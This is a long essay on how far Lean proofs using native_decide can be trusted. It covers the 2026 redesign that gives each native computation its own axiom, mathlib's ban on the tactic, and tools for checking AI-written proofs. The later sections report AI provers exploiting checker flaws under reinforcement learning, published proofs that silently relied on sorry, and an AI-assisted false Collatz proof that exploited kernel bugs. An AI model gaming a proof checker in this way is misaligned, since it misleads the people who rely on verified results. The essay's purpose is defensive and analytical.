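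The developers' position has since moved a little. In October, de Moura (2026) wrote in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the developers want to verify parts of the compiler. He also described a way to rely on it less. Con-leche is a new kernel, written in Lean and proved consistent, but a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make it run incorrectly. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The same bug is unlikely to exist in both compilers, so a proof that passes both kernels is much safer.

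In principle, developers could protect the certificate checker inside `bv_decide` in the same way, since it is one fixed program. `native_decide` is harder to protect because each user can give it a new program, and somebody would have to translate and verify every one.

### One axiom per computation

The 2026 redesign is more modest than most of these proposals. It changes how a native result enters a proof but leaves the compiler unchanged. Breitner announced it in February as the implementation of proposal RFC 12216, and it was released in Lean 4.29 on 27 March.

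Both `native_decide` and `bv_decide` now rely on `nativeEqTrue`, a function described in Lean's documentation. Each tactic gives it a Boolean expression with no free variables. The function compiles and runs the expression, and only if the result is `true` does it add an axiom stating that the expression equals `true`. The kernel treats this axiom like any other assumption and does not call the compiler.

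Breitner showed the effect on a small test theorem, `bv_axiomCheck`. Before the change, its axiom report listed `ofReduceBool` and `trustCompiler` alongside the three standard axioms. Afterwards, it listed `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5` in place of those two. The new name includes the theorem's name, a marker that the axiom is native, and the tactic's name. In an editor, users can click on it to jump to where the tactic ran. A theorem that relies on several native computations has several such axioms.

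The old machinery stayed for a while as a deprecated feature. According to The Lean Language Reference, the developers removed `trustCompiler` and the related machinery in Lean 4.35. The machinery included `ofReduceNat`, a counterpart of `ofReduceBool` for natural numbers that nobody seemed to use. Carneiro had already called for removing `ofReduceNat` when Inoue (2025) asked what it was for in *where is `Lean.ofReduceNat` used?*.

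The redesign meets several of the requests from 2025. Srinivas can tell which native results came from which tactic, and Carneiro has the separate label for `bv_decide` that he wanted. Each axiom also states the evaluated expression, as Böving suggested. If someone repeated the random-byte trick with two native results, the report would list two axioms that plainly contradict each other.

It also largely settles the argument about lean4checker, because an external checker no longer needs a compiler to process a native proof. It can treat the native result as a named assumption and check everything else, which is close to what Carneiro asked for in 2023. Lean4lean can do this too, without an interpreter, but it still cannot verify whether the assumption is true.

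Carneiro's main request remains unmet, because the axiom report does not list the overrides behind a native result. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0* (2026) and Breitner's announcement both describe an axiom for the equality that the computation produced, but neither mentions a record of `implemented_by`, `extern` or `csimp`. If Carneiro repeated his demonstration with the new tactics, the report would show an axiom stating that his program returns `true`, but not the rule that made it do so.

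The new names don't prevent cheating either. `nativeEqTrue` takes the tactic's name from the code that calls it, so another tactic could pass in `bv_decide`. Carneiro had already conceded this limit to Böving in 2025.

The Lean Language Reference takes a position between his and Böving's. It treats native evaluation inside an honest tactic such as `bv_decide` as generally trustworthy, because the extra trusted code is "still fixed and vetted". For native evaluation in general, it counts every `implemented_by` and `extern` in the libraries as trusted code. To find out which of these affected a particular result, an auditor still has to work out from the source which were in force when Lean compiled it.

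## Mathlib's ban and the checking of AI-written proofs

A project that cannot easily audit native proofs can ban them. Carneiro proposed this for mathlib in the 2022 Cheval discussion, with a possible exception for theorems that need compiled evaluation, which would go in a clearly marked subfolder. De Moura agreed to the ban but did not take up the subfolder idea. He said he deeply regretted adding the feature, partly because it kept causing the same confusion.

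### Trust budgets

Carneiro did not call for a complete ban, because he thought some applications have more "trust budget" than others. He considered native evaluation unsuitable for a big theorem whose readers want to look at the axiom report and be convinced, and for any proof that people want to export to an external verifier. Both descriptions fit much of mathlib, because other people build on it. A single native proof deep in the library would add its axiom to the report of every theorem that depends on that proof.

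He thought native evaluation was a good choice when a proof includes a large computation. His example was the four-colour theorem, which says that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s with a computer search through far more cases than a person could check. In a formal version, the kernel could check the mathematical argument, and the compiled program could do the computation that would otherwise be infeasible.

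Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, pointed out that mathematicians already accept much less assurance. His example was the proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes. The proof handles numbers above 10^30 in hundreds of pages of hard mathematics, where any mistake would be a catastrophe until somebody fixed it. It handles smaller numbers with a program that its authors ran once and that maybe nobody else looked at. Buzzard thought native evaluation was acceptable for the computation but not for the hard mathematics. Ulrik Buchholtz, another participant, added that native evaluation would still be many orders of magnitude more trustworthy than C code that mathematicians had hacked together.

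This supports Carneiro's graded view, in which native evaluation gives less assurance than a kernel proof but more than an unverified program.

De Moura also accepted some uses of native evaluation, such as quick experiments and software verification projects with no adversarial members. But he thought it was hard to explain to users how much they give up by using it, and he feared that a malicious contributor could exploit a compiler bug to get an invalid proof into mathlib. He was right about the first problem. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a thread begun by Jason Rute (2025), the mathematician Boris Alexeev said that he had unknowingly posted proofs that used `native_decide`.

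### Enforcing the ban

In May 2025 Michael Rothgang noticed that mathlib's automatic checks on proposed changes did not enforce the ban on `native_decide`. He wrote a linter, a program that flags unwanted patterns in source code, to catch the tactic. In the Rothgang thread, Damiano Testa asked whether the linter should look for the axiom `ofReduceBool` instead.

A search for `native_decide` has to cover every way of writing it. Miller pointed out that users can also write `decide +native` or set the same option in a longer form, and he was not sure how to detect all of these reliably. An axiom check detects native evaluation however the user wrote it. Rute had made a similar point in his thread on proving `False` that month. Carneiro's random-byte proof called `reduceBool` directly, so a filter that bans tactics by name would have missed it.

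An axiom check takes a lot of computation because it has to follow everything a theorem depends on. Wieser suggested running it once over the whole library, so that it would not trace shared lemmas again for every theorem. Miller at first thought the axiom check was enough, but later decided the linter was useful too, since it can quickly show a contributor what is wrong. Julian Berman suggested running nanoda on mathlib to recheck the proofs and confirm that they use no extra axioms.

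In December 2025 Morrison said that mathlib does not allow `native_decide`, and that anyone can use `#print axioms` to confirm that a proof avoids it. Since Lean 4.29, checking for `ofReduceBool` no longer works, because each native computation has its own axiom. The Lean Language Reference advises readers to look for `_native` in the axioms' names. A stricter check allows only the three standard axioms, so it does not depend on names that a tactic could choose.

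Other projects have adopted the same rule, which restricts some more than others. Buzzard keeps `native_decide` out of his project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. He said in the Meiburg thread that this was "very cheap for me", because the proof is conceptual and he could not see where the tactic would help.

lean4checker rejected the Equational Theories project's proof that its list contained every equation up to a certain size (*Mathlib Bump*, a thread begun by Pietro Monticone, 2024). According to a comment in the file, the proof used `native_decide` "for now", and avoiding it would take more serious engineering. Nobody had noticed this earlier because the project had set up the check badly. Breitner saw that the check had been finishing in four seconds, far too fast to have covered all the proofs.

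Srinivas said that using `native_decide` was "always a red flag". Terence Tao, who led the project, asked whether they could turn off lean4checker in the short term. Carneiro suggested commenting out the one proof instead, so that lean4checker could keep checking everything else, and Srinivas preferred this. Carneiro also said he "would really love" to support native proofs in lean4lean.

### AI provers that use native_decide

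Most of these arguments assumed that a person had written the proof. In May 2025 GasStationManager, who had built a proof-checking tool called SafeVerify, ran it on the AI system Kimina Prover's published solutions to miniF2F, a set of competition problems. Eleven of the solutions used `native_decide`. GasStationManager examined one of them with the help of OpenAI's model o3 and found that the tactic only counted the elements of a small set.

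That July the company Harmonic announced its results on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and its proofs also used the tactic. Morrison reviewed the uses by hand. According to Voss's summary in the Rute thread on standards, Morrison concluded that they were fine but a bit scary, because the compiled programs had produced runtime errors.

By December, users had also seen the tactic in proofs by Claude Opus 4.5. GasStationManager thought most of these uses were benign, typically small calculations for the base cases of an argument, and proposed a way to check them without reviewing each one by hand. Under this proposal, a use of `native_decide` counts as verified if someone can find a Lean proof of the same goal without it. GasStationManager's tool, ReplaceNativeDecide, has a Claude agent try to replace each use, one at a time, with an explicit proof. If other attempts fail, the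 agent is instructed to work through the computation and prove the steps.

GasStationManager tested the agent on the Olympiad solutions by Harmonic's prover Aristotle and on a few of Kimina's. The agent eventually replaced every use of `native_decide`. After a replacement, a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true no longer needs to care whether the compiler worked correctly, though the replacement does not show that it did. The test covered only small computations, not the huge certificates that `bv_decide` handles.

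GasStationManager did not want to abolish `native_decide`, and thought people could keep two proofs, one for speed and one for security. Morrison wanted to remind the owners of AI provers that the tactic should be off by default.

In the same discussion, the mathematician Thomas Bloom asked why the tactic existed if it could prove false statements. Buzzard answered that people can easily cheat with it, but if they choose not to, it calculates as accurately as Python. That answer is reasonable when the author is human, but less reassuring when the author is a model whose training rewards any proof the checker accepts.

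### How training finds rare mismatches

In reinforcement learning, a prover generates many attempts, a checker accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted kinds of attempt more likely. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025) argued that with enough exploration a model will find any flaw in the checker, and that if exploiting the flaw helps it pass, training will reinforce that behavior. The developers may not notice, because the false proof looks like a success.

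A rare disagreement between the compiler and the kernel matters more for AI than for people. A mathematician is unlikely to call a function on the strange input that triggers the bug, and has no reason to keep doing so. An AI prover makes far more attempts, and once it finds the bug, it starts being rewarded for using it.

Wang Jingting had already noticed that some published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover V2 were invalid because of a different bug. In an old version of Lean, the search command `apply?` could fail and silently fill the gap with `sorry`. An axiom report would have exposed these proofs.

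GasStationManager suggested planting false statements among the training problems, so that a "proof" of one would reveal a broken checker. But if developers discarded the models they caught, they might be left with models that had learned to avoid the traps. Rute was more optimistic and thought a small, carefully inspected checker that also compared theorem statements and axioms would remove most of the problem. GasStationManager agreed that this was necessary, but asked what would happen if someone really wanted to use `native_decide`. That question led to the Voss thread on trusting the tactic, which Carneiro split off from this one.

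Carneiro's only comment on AI-written proofs in the remaining thread was a joke. After o3 and Claude Opus 4 spotted the gap in a DeepSeek proof by reading it, he said he wanted to use the method to grade "AI slop" proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. His response to a November 2024 proposal for automatic payments for Lean proofs is more relevant. According to Voss's summary, he said that Lean was not really designed for this and that money would encourage people to find and abuse exploits. He was talking about people, but a training reward creates much the same incentive for an AI model.

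In July 2025 Zwarich, one of Lean's developers, wanted a plan to fix all the known `native_decide` bugs, starting with those that AI provers were likely to hit while training on mathlib and leaving for later those that only a deliberate attacker would find.

Such a bug can look ordinary. The security company Trail of Bits later found one in a Lean string function while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code-review method. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that if a program asks this function for a one-byte slice at an extremely large position, the function should by definition return the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Lean could therefore prove that an empty string equalled a non-empty one, and from that Fermat's Last Theorem.

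This exploit needed no user-written override and no input or output. It worked in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part within about three hours and corrected the remaining mismatch five days after the report. The axiom report listed a native axiom, so a project with mathlib's rule would have rejected the proof before anyone knew about the bug.

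### Honest and malicious proofs

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones. An attempt is honest if it is meant to produce a valid proof, even if it contains mistakes or relies on buggy tactics. It is malicious if its code is written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

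The label is practical, though it may sound unfair to the model. Someone who receives an unreviewed proof cannot tell whether the model learned an exploit in training. In the Rute thread, Timothy Chow similarly counted an AI with no bad intentions as a kind of adversary if it is good at finding and exploiting subtle bugs.

For honest proofs, the manual recommends Lean's ordinary checks, the axiom report and lean4checker. For possibly malicious ones it recommends comparator, a tool that Lean's developers introduced in 2025. It works as follows:

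1. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. The prover submits a solution file with the same theorem and a proof.
3. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment that stops its code from tampering with the rest of the computer, and exports the resulting proof.
4. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the theorem and all the definitions behind it match the challenge, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

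With the `--paranoid` option, several independently written kernels must accept the proof. Lean comes with five: the official one, con-leche, con-ron, lean4lean and nanoda. The reader still has to trust comparator and its sandbox, assume that the kernels do not all share a bug, and check that the challenge states the right theorem.

Carneiro had commented in 2023 that people should treat Lean as an untrusted proof compiler, and Voss recalled the comment with approval. Comparator treats Lean this way by letting it produce the proof in the sandbox and checking the result elsewhere.

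A native proof fails this test unless the person who set the challenge permits its axiom. The same rule applies even to `bv_decide`, which the manual describes as generally trustworthy in honest use. This is sensible because an untrusted file could redefine the tactic, as Carneiro did in his tampering demonstration.

Some of the best-known AI proofs of 2026 met this standard without native evaluation. In August, Claude wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the proof uses only the three standard axioms, which rules out `native_decide`. According to the companion paper, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, both comparator and nanoda checked it. The proof adapts files from Buzzard's project and supports his view that this theorem does not need the tactic.

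noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* found no `native_decide` in the main files of ten results that OpenAI released that month. Lean's leaderboard for AI formalisation likewise accepts only solutions that pass comparator. So a ban on native evaluation has not kept AI provers from major results, though theorems that depend on enormous computations would be a harder test.

### A bug in the kernel

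The case for the ban assumes that the kernel deserves more trust than the compiler. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

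Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced this to a kernel bug, now known as issue 14576, and reduced it to a short proof of `False`. The kernel failed to check part of certain type definitions, so a proof could contain an invalid expression there undetected. The developers pushed a fix an hour after the report, according to de Moura's postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

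Banning `native_decide` does not protect against such a kernel bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that an attacker could exploit it even when the user ran comparator. In one way a kernel bug is worse than a compiler bug, because it adds no axiom to the report that would reveal it.

Nanoda had a different bug from the official kernel's. Its developer had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report, and Kumar's proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report. Breitner suggested that models had become strong enough to find such bugs. Lean4lean shared the official kernel's bug because its code for these definitions is a port of the official code, which makes the two checkers less independent than they look.

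A release six days earlier, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), had fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol, though this bug did not affect comparator. For another kernel bug, The Lean Language Reference records that nanoda also accepted the bogus proof, while the developers believe lean4lean was not affected. De Moura said of the Collatz bug, "This is going to keep happening," in a comment that Openwall (2026) quotes.

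Reviewers of Kumar's proof, including Claude, could see that it was cheating. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a bet in which one party expects that within a year a false proof will survive both human and AI scrutiny.

The ban rests on the claim that people can defend the kernel better than the compiler, and the evidence still supports that claim even though these bugs show that the kernel is fallible. Kumar's proof had to exploit separate bugs in two programs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. It also had to use metaprogramming to send a definition straight to the kernel, because Lean's normal front end would have caught the error. The heartbeat proof of `False` used only ordinary tactics, so an AI prover could come across something like it much more easily during training.

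The kernel's job is also small enough for many people to write their own version. In November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena was testing more than thirty checkers, some of them variants of one another, on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. None of the five that come with Lean accepted an invalid proof, although con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict on three. Lean4lean rejected seven valid proofs, which is inconvenient but does not threaten soundness. These results do not guarantee that the next exploit will fail, because past bugs are easier to test for than unknown ones. But native programs have no comparable set of independent compilers to check them.

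Issue 14576 concerned type definitions, not fast arithmetic, so it differed from the two soundness bugs that Carneiro blamed on the kernel's growing list of built-in operations. Those two bugs matter to anyone who hopes to replace `native_decide` by making the kernel faster. A native computation adds an axiom that a project can refuse, whereas every Lean user has to trust a new kernel operation, which does not appear in the axiom report.
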